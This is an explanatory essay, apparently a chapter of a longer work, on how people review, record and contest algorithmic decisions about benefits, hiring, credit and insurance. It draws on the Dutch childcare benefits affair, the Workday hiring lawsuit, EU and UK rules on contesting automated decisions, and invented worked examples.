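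According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They had the authority to clear a family, but they started with a file the system had marked as suspicious and could not check whether the suspicion was justified. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

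The administration read the law as all or nothing, so a family could lose a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small contribution that a parent could not prove she had paid. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no usable answer, and some received their files with many pages blacked out.

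The model influenced whom officials investigated, but it does not explain the whole affair. Officials also pursued parents without using a risk score, because they suspected particular childminding agencies of fraud. Choosing files at random would not have singled out people without Dutch nationality, but mistakes would still have ruined families because officials and judges read the law harshly.

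A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The finance ministry had to pay the data protection authority's €2.75 million fine for the use of nationality, so the money stayed within the state. Tens of thousands of families had lived with the debts for years. The state eventually explained itself and began to pay compensation, but few of the people who had made the decisions faced consequences close to what the families had suffered.

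### Does blame push reviewers to defer?

An official has a reason to follow a model's advice, even when he doubts it, if he expects more blame for a mistake made after rejecting the advice than for one made after following it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2025, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the AI system's role varied. The table gives the share of jurors who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

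| What the jurors read about the AI system | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use one | 56% | 65% |
| It also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Jurors were harsher on the radiologist for disagreeing with a system that turned out to be right. Agreeing with one that turned out to be wrong did not clearly protect the radiologist, compared with using no system. Telling jurors about the system's false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the drop was small enough to be chance.

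These figures allow a rough estimate of the pressure on a reviewer. Suppose a caseworker cares only about avoiding blame, and faces a 73% chance of it if he wrongly overrides the model and a 50% chance if he wrongly follows it. If *q* is his estimate of the chance that the model is wrong, overriding is safer for him when:

(1 − *q*) × 0.73 < *q* × 0.50

This holds when *q* is above about 59%. A caseworker who wanted only to be right would override above 50%, so the distortion affects only the closest cases. But it grows quickly if some mistakes stay hidden. Suppose auditors find every wrong payment, but only one wrongful refusal in ten comes to light, because most claimants never complain. The 0.50 becomes 0.05, and the caseworker has to be about 94% sure that the model is wrong before it is safe for him to pay Dana.

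The second calculation uses invented rates of discovery, and the first borrows figures from an experiment in which the only error was a missed illness, so no juror judged a radiologist who had followed a false alarm. The experiment measured jurors' reactions and didn't test whether fear of jurors makes radiologists defer. Judges who detained more high-risk defendants just before elections may have been avoiding blame, but call screeners in Allegheny County often overrode wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor first. Fear of blame seems a plausible cause of deference, but nobody has measured how strong it is among officials who decide about benefits or jobs.

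### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but didn't sue any of the employers.

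US employment discrimination laws apply to employers, defined to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor uses software or has staff read résumés. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

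Lin asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly removes everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who used the tool without knowing this could not be guilty of intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be. She nevertheless dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever the intent, went ahead.

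Workday relied on an earlier appeal ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of these laws. The appeal judges had reasoned that an employer that has to pay for discrimination will soon correct its staff. A recruiter who clicks "reject" is therefore better protected than the radiologist in the experiment. Lin didn't extend this protection to Workday, which has ample resources and, according to Mobley's complaint, is not under its customers' close control.

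The 2024 order took Mobley's allegations as true to decide whether the case could continue. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective claim. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to new claims, including a claim that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of disability. In September the applicants asked for permission to sue as a class, arguing that separate lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026).

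On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Boursorama's translated Reuters report, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, describes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge whether Workday had acted as an agent one job at a time.

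Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any claim that a rejection by itself shows the software played a part. But most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so the comparison is of little use without the rates for each group of employers. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

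Workday's defence depends on whether recruiters judged each applicant themselves. If they did, the vendor has a good argument that it made no decisions. If they followed the software almost every time, *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the vendor should count as an agent even though the recruiters were free to disagree. Contracts could then determine how the vendor and the employer share the cost. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have similarly treated anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf as an agent, including through an automated system. The agreement between the judge, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang suggests, because California finished its rules, and the lawyers wrote their latest complaint, after Lin's order.

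The 15,000 people also have the practical problem of proving that Workday's disputed features ever scored them. Workday argues that for most of them there is no such evidence. An applicant can't see whether an employer had switched a feature on, so the evidence would have to come from Workday's and its customers' records.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Public agencies often answer criticism of a tool as Workday does, by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance, and documents about risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

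He argues that these policies allow agencies to use an algorithm on the assumption that a person will correct its mistakes, although most evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. The policies therefore make poor tools look safe. They also let vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm to the officials who operate the tools, as in Elish's crumple zone.

Northpointe, which makes a widely used criminal risk score called COMPAS, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and encouraged staff to override it when appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Both courts defended the use of an imperfect tool on the grounds that a judge could correct it.

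Green's reading of the evidence is right about the average reviewer but too pessimistic about some, such as the screeners in Allegheny County. His argument still holds if some reviewers succeed, as long as agencies rely on reviewers without checking whether they do. He infers from the policies and the experiments that oversight rules legitimise bad tools. He did not compare the tools agencies bought under such rules with those they bought without them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

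His remedy, institutional oversight, has two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the proposed form of human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer does not make it acceptable. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the justification has passed public review and been approved.

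### What the proof would cost

Suppose caseworkers in Dana's city are wrong in 7.5% of claims without the model, and the city expects the model to cut this to 5%. It assigns claims at random to caseworkers with and without the model. A standard formula gives the number of claims it needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

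Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The city needs about 1,470 claims in each group, or about 2,900 in total. Somebody has to investigate each claim thoroughly to find the right answer, which at two hours a claim would take one employee about three and a half years. If the model cut errors only to 6.5%, the city would need about 20,400 claims and 24 years of work.

A national agency could afford either trial, but a small city probably couldn't. Ten cities that share a model could split the cost, although a good result in one city might not hold in another where caseworkers have half as much time for each file.

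Waiting also does harm. If the city decides 20,000 claims a year and the model really would prevent 25 errors in every thousand, each year without it means 500 more wrong decisions. Meanwhile, the claims are decided by officials who have never had to prove that they decide well. Asylum judges in San Francisco, for example, differ widely in their decisions, and no legislature approved those differences in advance. Green himself accepts that there is evidence that algorithms often predict more accurately than public servants.

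But Green's standard already compares the tool with unaided officials, and a randomised trial would produce evidence about both. The city might learn for the first time how often its caseworkers are wrong. The case for requiring proof before use is strongest when a mistake would affect many people before anyone noticed, as happened with Robodebt's averaging rule. A limited trial exposes fewer people to such a mistake while the city gathers evidence.

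Public approval is a weaker safeguard than evidence. The Dutch parliament passed the law that ruined families, at a time when many politicians wanted a hard line on benefit fraud, and it might well have approved the risk model too. Approval would at least leave a record of who supported the tool and why, so voters and journalists could question them later.

### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

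None of these forums can judge a decision if nobody can find out how it was made. Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability, which means recording enough of the whole process, both technical and human, for an outsider to examine a single decision or the system that produced it. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which judges examine how a public body reached its decision.

Proponents of reviewability criticise research that concentrates on explaining the model. Bad decisions often have other causes, such as the system's purpose or a wrong assumption about the data. Dana can learn from an explanation that a second wage raised her score, but not that the city knew the register was slow. Explanations also leave the person affected to work out what went wrong. Reviewability gives more of that work to auditors, regulators and courts.

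Their framework covers everything from the decision to commission a system to the investigation of its effects. For Dana's refusal, an outsider would need records such as these:

| Stage | Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The reasons for buying the model, who approved it, and the contract | Whether anyone asked about the register, and who agreed to fix faults |
| Design and testing | The model's version, training data and error rates for different groups | Whether the vendor knew that the model did badly on people who had changed jobs |
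| Threshold | Who chose 0.60, when and why | How the city weighed wrong refusals against wrong payments |
| Data | A copy of the wages the model used, with their source and date | That the job which ended in March was still listed |
| Score | The result, and exactly what the caseworker's screen showed | Whether the screen mentioned the second wage |
| Review | The documents he opened, the time he spent, his reasons and any judgement he made before seeing the score | Whether he read the letter |
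| Working conditions | His training, his files for the day and the rules on overrides | Whether he had a real chance to disagree |
| Outcome | The notice, the date her payments stopped, her complaint and any correction | How long the error lasted, and whether the city looked for others like it |

An auditor with a saved copy of the model and the data could also rerun Dana's case without the second wage and see whether the score fell below 0.60.

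Many organisations lack such records because nobody thought to keep them, which Cobbe and her co-authors call unwitting opacity. Providing more records doesn't always help, because an agency can bury a fault in 10,000 pages, either on purpose or by failing to consider what the reader needs. The records also contain personal information about claimants and staff, so the city has to limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

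The records should cover more people than the reviewer. Software logs a caseworker's clicks automatically, but a manager can set a threshold in a meeting where nobody takes minutes. If only the log survives, an investigator can prove that the caseworker spent ten seconds on Dana's file, but can't prove anything about the people who gave him forty files and a faulty register.

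## How can the person affected challenge the decision?

Records of a decision are useful only if somebody asks to see them. Often the only person with a reason to ask is the one affected, such as Dana, who has just lost her housing allowance and knows less about the decision than anyone else involved. Contestability is her practical ability to challenge the decision and get it changed.

She may want four things: notice, reasons, a hearing and a changed outcome. With notice, she learns that the city has refused her claim, that a model played a part, and how to object. With reasons, she learns that the city counted a second wage. At a hearing, she can show her employer's letter to someone who has to consider it. With a changed outcome, she gets the allowance, including the missing months. The city may give her only some of these. For example, it may send clear reasons but have nobody to take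 her call, or give her a sympathetic caseworker who can't reverse the refusal.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons for the decision, or have no way to check the reasons she gets. She may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or her appeal may go to a body with no clear standard for success. She may also win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves it in the file. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on missing reasons and neglected the other four problems.

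Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 to see where challenges fail in practice. Among the cases that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people who got none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access to evidence caused the wins. Another problem is that Stewart coded every case alone, and counted a borderline case as having partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system. A case could therefore be counted as having evidence just because it was well argued.

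### Why a hearing can be worth less than it seems

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron was one of the first to explain how automation weakens these protections. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes American agencies whose software was ending people's health coverage and food stamps. The US Constitution entitles people to notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes away such benefits, but systems in California and Texas had ended them without warning. Other agencies sent notices that gave almost no reasons, in some cases because their software kept no record of the facts and rules it applied.

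Hearings continued, but Citron argued that they had lost much of their value. A hearing officer may assume that the computer is right, and American courts don't treat this as disqualifying bias, which usually requires a personal connection such as a financial interest. To overcome the assumption, a claimant might need an expert to read the code. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court decides whether to require such extra steps by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. An expert would usually cost too much for a court to require one.

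Citron objected that this calculation includes all of the cost but only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose an expert costs $50,000 and a fault in the code has cost the claimant $2,000. The expert isn't worth hiring for her case alone. But if the same fault has affected 1,000 people, the expert costs $50 for each of them, and once programmers correct the code, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost. Extra procedure rarely has this effect when people make the decisions. For example, a school that gives every suspended child a full hearing has to pay for each one.

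She also showed that a claimant may not know what kind of mistake to complain about. In her example, a 60-year-old woman in Colorado loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal rules count her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the state's software does not. A worker may have entered the visit to her sister wrongly, or the programmers, who changed more than 900 rules when they turned them into code, may have excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. The software also required staff to enter whether she was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required. She needs a hearing if the fact was wrong, but if the programmers had invented a rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on it before it applied to anyone.

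Citron gave no figures for how often hearing officers defer to computers, and judges in later studies departed from risk scores fairly often. But her point about cost doesn't depend on how often officers defer. She wanted agencies to investigate and test their own systems, so that finding a fault wouldn't depend on whether a single claimant could pay for an expert.

### Four ways to write a right to contest

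Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide rules such as audits. They compared existing schemes for disputes, including the American one for credit card charges. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their four models, which depend on two choices. Lawmakers can fix the details in advance or leave them for others to work out, and they can provide only a procedure or add grounds on which a person is entitled to win. The four models might apply to Dana as follows.

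| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | She has six weeks to object, and the city has 30 days to reply | The same deadlines, and the city must reverse any refusal that relied on wages she did not earn |
| Details left open | She may contest the refusal, and the city chooses how | She may contest an unfair refusal, and officials and courts work out what "unfair" means |

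Fixed deadlines are easier than open wording for a claimant to use without a lawyer. Open wording can suit both a benefit claim and a job application, but it lets the organisation that made the decision design the procedure for challenging it. The EU's right to contest an automated decision, in Article 22 of the GDPR, is worded fairly openly. Organisations must let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision, but the article sets no special deadline for the review and doesn't define a good objection.

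### The rights in Europe

A dispute over a phone contract clarified how much explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she might not be able to pay. She asked the credit firm how it had reached this result. An Austrian court ruled that the firm had not explained enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling took no action, so she had to go to court again.

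On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-203/22) that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the firm can't simply hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

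That judgment concerns automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers many joint decisions, because it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. Dana could ask her city to explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article gives her no right to a new decision, so she would still need an ordinary appeal to get one.

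Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But the article depends on the high-risk category, so Dana probably can't count on it before December 2027.

The UK's Article 22C requires four safeguards for automated decisions, which are information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. These provide notice and something like a hearing, but Article 22C doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be or require anyone to change the outcome.

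Article 22C also doesn't require the human to be someone new. *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2021) cites research from 1980 in which people saw an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker heard it. If the city's software refused Dana, any caseworker would be new to her case but might still see "refuse, 0.64" at the top of the file. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people be able to present legally relevant facts that the system left out. A review that only ran the model again would refuse Dana again, because the model can't use her letter.

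### One refused loan

The Austrian ruling's suggestion about different data describes what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which facts would have to be different for the decision to change. In an invented example, Omar applies for a loan. The lender's model adds up points and approves anyone who scores at least 40.

| | Omar's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, 2 points per €100 | €2,400 | +48 |
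| Monthly debt payments, minus 3 points per €100 | €600 | −18 |
| Time in current job, 4 points per year | 1 year | +4 |
| Total | | 34 |

Omar is six points short. The lender could truthfully tell him that it would have approved the loan if his debt payments had been €400 a month. It could also tell him that he needed an income of €2,700, or two and a half years in his job. Each change brings the total to exactly 40.

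A computer finds such statements by searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 40

Here x is Omar's actual record, x′ is the altered record, f is the score, and d measures how far apart the two records are. The search uses only the model's outputs, so the lender can keep the formula secret. But somebody has to choose d, and a different choice can lead to different advice for the same applicant from the same model. For example, d determines whether €200 less debt counts as a smaller change than €300 more income, and Omar may be able to make only one of those changes.

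### Advice for next time, or grounds for an appeal

If the lender's data are right, Omar now knows he can get a loan later by paying off some debt and applying again. Researchers call this recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct, from contestability, where the person thinks it was wrong.

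Suppose instead that Omar repaid one of his loans last year, and his debt payments really are €400. He learns from the lender's explanation that the debt figure was decisive, and that the lender's own rule would have approved him with the correct figure. He then knows to look for proof of repayment, which gives him the grounds for an appeal that the explanation alone does not.

The advice might also have misled him. Suppose the debt figure is correct but the lender missed €300 of Omar's monthly income. If its letter mentions only debts, he may spend a year paying them down even though he already passes the test on his actual income. A full copy of the data about him would have been more useful than the advice.

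A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the scoring rule is sound. If time in a job doesn't predict whether people repay, Omar can't learn this from being told he needed another 18 months. He would need to know how other applicants fared, which only the lender or an auditor can find out.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A bank statement showing that the loan payments stopped might be enough for the lender to look again, while a letter from the other bank confirming repayment should be enough to overturn the decision. Information about uncertainty can work similarly. If Dana learned that an equally accurate model would have scored her at 0.57, below the threshold, that would be a good reason for someone to read her file, but it wouldn't prove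 that she was entitled to the allowance.

Stewart proposes that people should be able to test the system themselves by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. Dana could rerun her claim without the second wage, or test any other change she chose, instead of relying on whichever explanation the city picked. An organisation might object that applicants could use the test to learn how to deceive the model, and in high-risk areas Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives. Dana would still need her employer's letter, because the test can't show which facts are true.

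### Designing a system that people can challenge

Many ethical guidelines mention "contestability", often without specifying what an organisation should build. In 2019 the Australian government proposed it as one of eight principles for AI and invited comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed it, from companies, universities, community groups and others. The submitters agreed that contestability protects individuals from more powerful organisations, but disagreed about whether it matters for its own sake or only because it leads to fairness and accountability.

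Most submissions described the same procedures people already use to challenge human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman or a court. Before anyone can use these procedures, somebody has to decide what people can contest, who may contest it, who answers for the decision and who reviews it. The person then receives notice of the decision and an explanation, and can choose to object, which leads to a review and a new decision. Few submissions discussed letting people object inside the system, for example on the screen where they see the result. One bank warned that human review could introduce bias and make outcomes inconsistent.

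Companies and academics wrote most of the submissions, and Lyons and her co-authors acknowledge that the people most exposed to automated decisions were poorly represented. The bank's worry and the public's need for review are both reasonable, but the submissions contain no evidence about how often human review on appeal improves decisions or makes them worse.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew on earlier research to develop a broader design framework in 2022. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* lists the framework's five features, which might work as follows in Dana's city.

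| Feature | In Dana's city |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | If a second model disagrees about a claim, the software sends the file to a person |
| Interactive control | Dana, or her caseworker, can correct the wage on screen before the decision |
| Explanations | The notice names the second wage and the legal rule on income |
| Human review on request | A caseworker who has authority to reverse the refusal reads the letter |
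| Tools for outside scrutiny | A tenants' group can see error rates and the source of the wage data |

The framework also contains six practices for the organisation, such as involving the people affected in the design, checking quality after launch and accepting outside oversight. If former benefit claimants had helped to design the city's system, one of them might have pointed out that the register is slow to drop old jobs. Catching a problem this way is cheaper than an appeal and helps people who would never appeal. But the framework is a synthesis of other researchers' proposals, most of them untested, so it lists practices to try without evidence about which ones work.

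### What 21 people wanted to know

In the summer of 2023, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who had rented out their homes to tourists, to learn what they would need to contest an algorithmic decision (*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, 2025). Each received a fictional letter from their city that accused them of renting illegally, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and mentioned an AI system. The researchers modelled the system on one that Amsterdam had planned to use to rank reports from neighbours and rental platforms, but had not put into operation by January 2024.

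Participants then saw a list of factors with weights, the kind of explanation that engineers often produce. The street code added 3.87 to the risk, and a detail about whether the report was anonymous added 2.5. All 21 wanted to know why the system had picked them out, but they couldn't learn this from the weights. One said the city should state what he or she had done wrong, and added, "Don't give me these numbers." A person accused of breaking a rule needs to know the rule and the evidence, and the street code is neither.

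Participants wanted to challenge different things depending on their situation, so a single standard explanation would have suited few of them. Someone with a licence could produce it, but someone who had never rented the place out would have to prove that something had not happened, and people began to question the system itself mainly in this second case. Those who knew little about AI had no use for details of how it worked, while those with experience of AI fairness wanted to examine the choice of data and how the city had developed the model.

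Many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought it unfair that an innocent person should have to correct the machine. One suggested that city employees contest the system's output before any letter went out, and a few wanted compensation for wasted time.

The interviews show what people would ask for, but none of the participants faced a real fine. Yurrita and colleagues also didn't test whether better explanations led to better appeals. Two thirds of the participants had medium or high knowledge of AI, and all of them had a property to rent out. A benefit claimant with no savings might care more about how soon she gets paid than about how the system works.

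### Most wrong decisions survive

Suppose Dana's city wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the city corrects 80 refusals and the other 920 stand. Even if every appeal succeeded, 900 would still stand. If half of the 1,000 appealed, with the original 80% success rate, 600 would stand. And if the slow wage register caused all of the refusals, the city could reverse them all by correcting the register and reopening the files.

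The proportions are similar in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide public health cover, mostly to people over 65. For many treatments, the patient's doctor must first ask the insurer for approval. KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiled the following figures from insurers' reports to the government.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied in full or in part | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
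| Share of denials that patients or doctors appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least in part | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all denials | 9.6% | 9.3% |

The number of denials rose by more than a quarter, while the chances of appealing and winning hardly changed. These figures cover denials by staff as well as any that involved software, so they can't show whether AI made insurers' decisions worse.

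The third row covers only denials that were appealed, and patients and doctors are likely to appeal the ones they expect to win. It therefore doesn't show that four out of five of all denials were wrong. In 2024, 88.5% of denials were not appealed. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, about 9% of all denials were wrong if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98% were wrong if none of them were. The true share could be anywhere in between.

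An appeal may also succeed even though the insurer made no mistake with the information it had. The doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal. The denial was still wrong from the patient's point of view, but a better model would not have prevented it, though a better request form might have. An insurer may also approve a small treatment because it costs less than a long dispute.

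In a lawsuit filed in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families claim that a model used to predict how long people need care after leaving hospital has an error rate of 90%, because insurers or judges reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed. They also claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, we can infer almost nothing from the reversals about the other 99.8%. To estimate the real error rate, somebody independent would have to examine a random sample of all denials, appealed or not. UnitedHealth denies that the model decides who gets cover.

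People who don't appeal may still disagree with the decision. Lyons and colleagues write that cost, lack of time and ignorance of legal rights can keep people from going to court. A person who needs care this week may pay for it or go without before an appeal ends. An organisation that assumes people who don't appeal agree with its decisions will underestimate its mistakes most among those who find it hardest to complain.

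### Challenging the rule, or challenging the case

Some participants in the holiday-rental interviews thought people could realistically challenge the system itself only as a group. If several neighbours received the same letter, they could compare cases and find a pattern that none of them could see alone. Several of the Australian submissions called for class actions, partly for a similar reason and partly because individual court cases cost too much.

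A centralised decision suits this kind of challenge, because one rule has produced every outcome. When the Australian government conceded in one woman's case that averaging could not establish her debt, the same argument applied to hundreds of thousands of other people. From 2017, members of a tribunal had already cancelled some Robodebt debts for the same reason, but the government didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so other people could not rely on them. The government went on sending demands for another two years.

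A court can also uphold a common rule, which then stays in force for everyone. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents with good individual cases kept losing as long as the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. People also have to discover that a common rule exists before they can challenge it. Dana and her neighbour may each believe that the city made a mistake only in their own case.

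Dana has a better chance to argue the facts when a caseworker and a model decide together. A caseworker who hasn't yet decided can read her letter and pay her, and she doesn't have to prove anything about the model. If he refuses her anyway, the model's part in the refusal is hard to challenge, because he may have followed its score or found her letter unconvincing, and he may not be sure which.

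Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had used COMPAS, a risk score whose workings are secret, when sentencing him. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because the judge had explained that other factors supported the sentence and the score had not determined it. Loomis could not test that explanation, because the judge had seen the score before passing sentence and no one had recorded what the sentence would have been without it. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, both sides could have compared it with the final one.

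Group challenges are also harder when hundreds of people share the decisions. An organisation can argue that each reviewer used the score differently, so a court must examine every case separately. Workday makes a similar argument about the recruiters who used its software. Challengers can rebut part of this argument with statistics showing that reviewers nearly always followed the model, but the organisation holds the records they would need.

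Under deferral, Dana would need to know which route her claim took. If the software refused the claim automatically, she should question the data and the threshold. If it passed her file to a caseworker, she should also ask what he read. A refusal letter that gave the route and the facts used would let her choose which of these challenges to make.

Her appeal could also help other people. When a caseworker finds that her second wage ended in March, he could report the error to whoever manages the register, and the city could search for other refused claimants whose jobs ended that spring. It could then reopen their files, and the neighbour who never objected would get her allowance too.

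## Is there a reason to want a human decider if the model is more accurate?

If Dana appeals, she expects a person to read her letter, which is easy to justify as long as people catch the model's mistakes. But suppose her city runs a proper test and finds that the model alone makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers do, with or without the model's help. A claimant who still insists on a human decider is then asking for a procedure that will give more people the wrong answer, though several lawyers and philosophers think she may be right to do so.

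### A reason nobody foresaw

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) contrasts two of Aristotle's maxims. The first is to treat like cases alike, which a model does automatically because the same data produce the same score. The second is that general rules can't get every case of human behaviour right. Individual justice builds on the second maxim and requires a decider to judge each person by their own circumstances rather than by what happened to similar people before.

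A model can't do this, however many facts it uses. It scores Dana by what it learned from earlier claimants with similar data, and anyone with the same data would get the same score. Extra data only makes the comparison group smaller. A person can notice something outside the data, or see that a familiar fact means something different in this case. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes a similar objection to predictive algorithms in court, where judges are supposed to examine the individual rather than rely on patterns in a population.

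Under American Social Security law, a claimant who misses the deadline for requesting a review can still get one if she had "good cause". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* lists examples such as serious illness, a death in the family, a fire that destroyed important records, or wrong information from the agency. It also includes "unusual or unavoidable circumstances", because no list could cover everything. If the late request is for a hearing, an administrative law judge weighs the excuse, according to the Social Security Administration's *Good Cause for Late Filing* (2017).

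In an invented case, Ruth gets a refusal and plans to ask for a hearing. Two days later a court picks her for a jury and keeps the jurors in a hotel for ten weeks, with no post and only supervised phone calls. By the time she gets home, the deadline for requesting a hearing has passed.

Suppose the agency uses a model trained on past excuses, which staff recorded by category. No category fits jury duty, so staff record Ruth's excuse as "other". Only 12% of past excuses in that category were good, so the model gives hers a 12% chance of being good and refuses her request. The error counts below are invented and cover 1,000 late requests.

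| | Model's mistakes | Judges' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 requests with a listed excuse | 38 | 73 |
| 100 requests marked "other" | 12 | 7 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 80 |

The model makes 30 fewer mistakes overall, but it refuses all 12 people in the "other" category who had good cause. The judges refuse three of those 12 and accept four bad excuses. If the judges took only the "other" requests and the model took the rest, they would make 45 mistakes in total, fewer than either would make alone.

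Ruth's case is partly an argument about accuracy, because a model can be more accurate on average but less accurate for people like her. That is a reason to send her request to a judge, but not the 900 ordinary requests, on which judges would make 35 more mistakes than the model.

A language model that read Ruth's own account might also do better than one given only "other". It could plausibly work out that a juror in a guarded hotel can't post a form. The agency would have to test this on excuses unlike any in its past files, and such excuses are hard to collect.

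### When individual attention helps

A judge can act on Ruth's reason only because the rule has an open clause. If the law had set a deadline with no exceptions, a judge who fully understood her situation would still have to turn her away. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq notes that benefits law often fixes in advance which facts count, so a reason outside that list makes no difference, regardless of who hears it.

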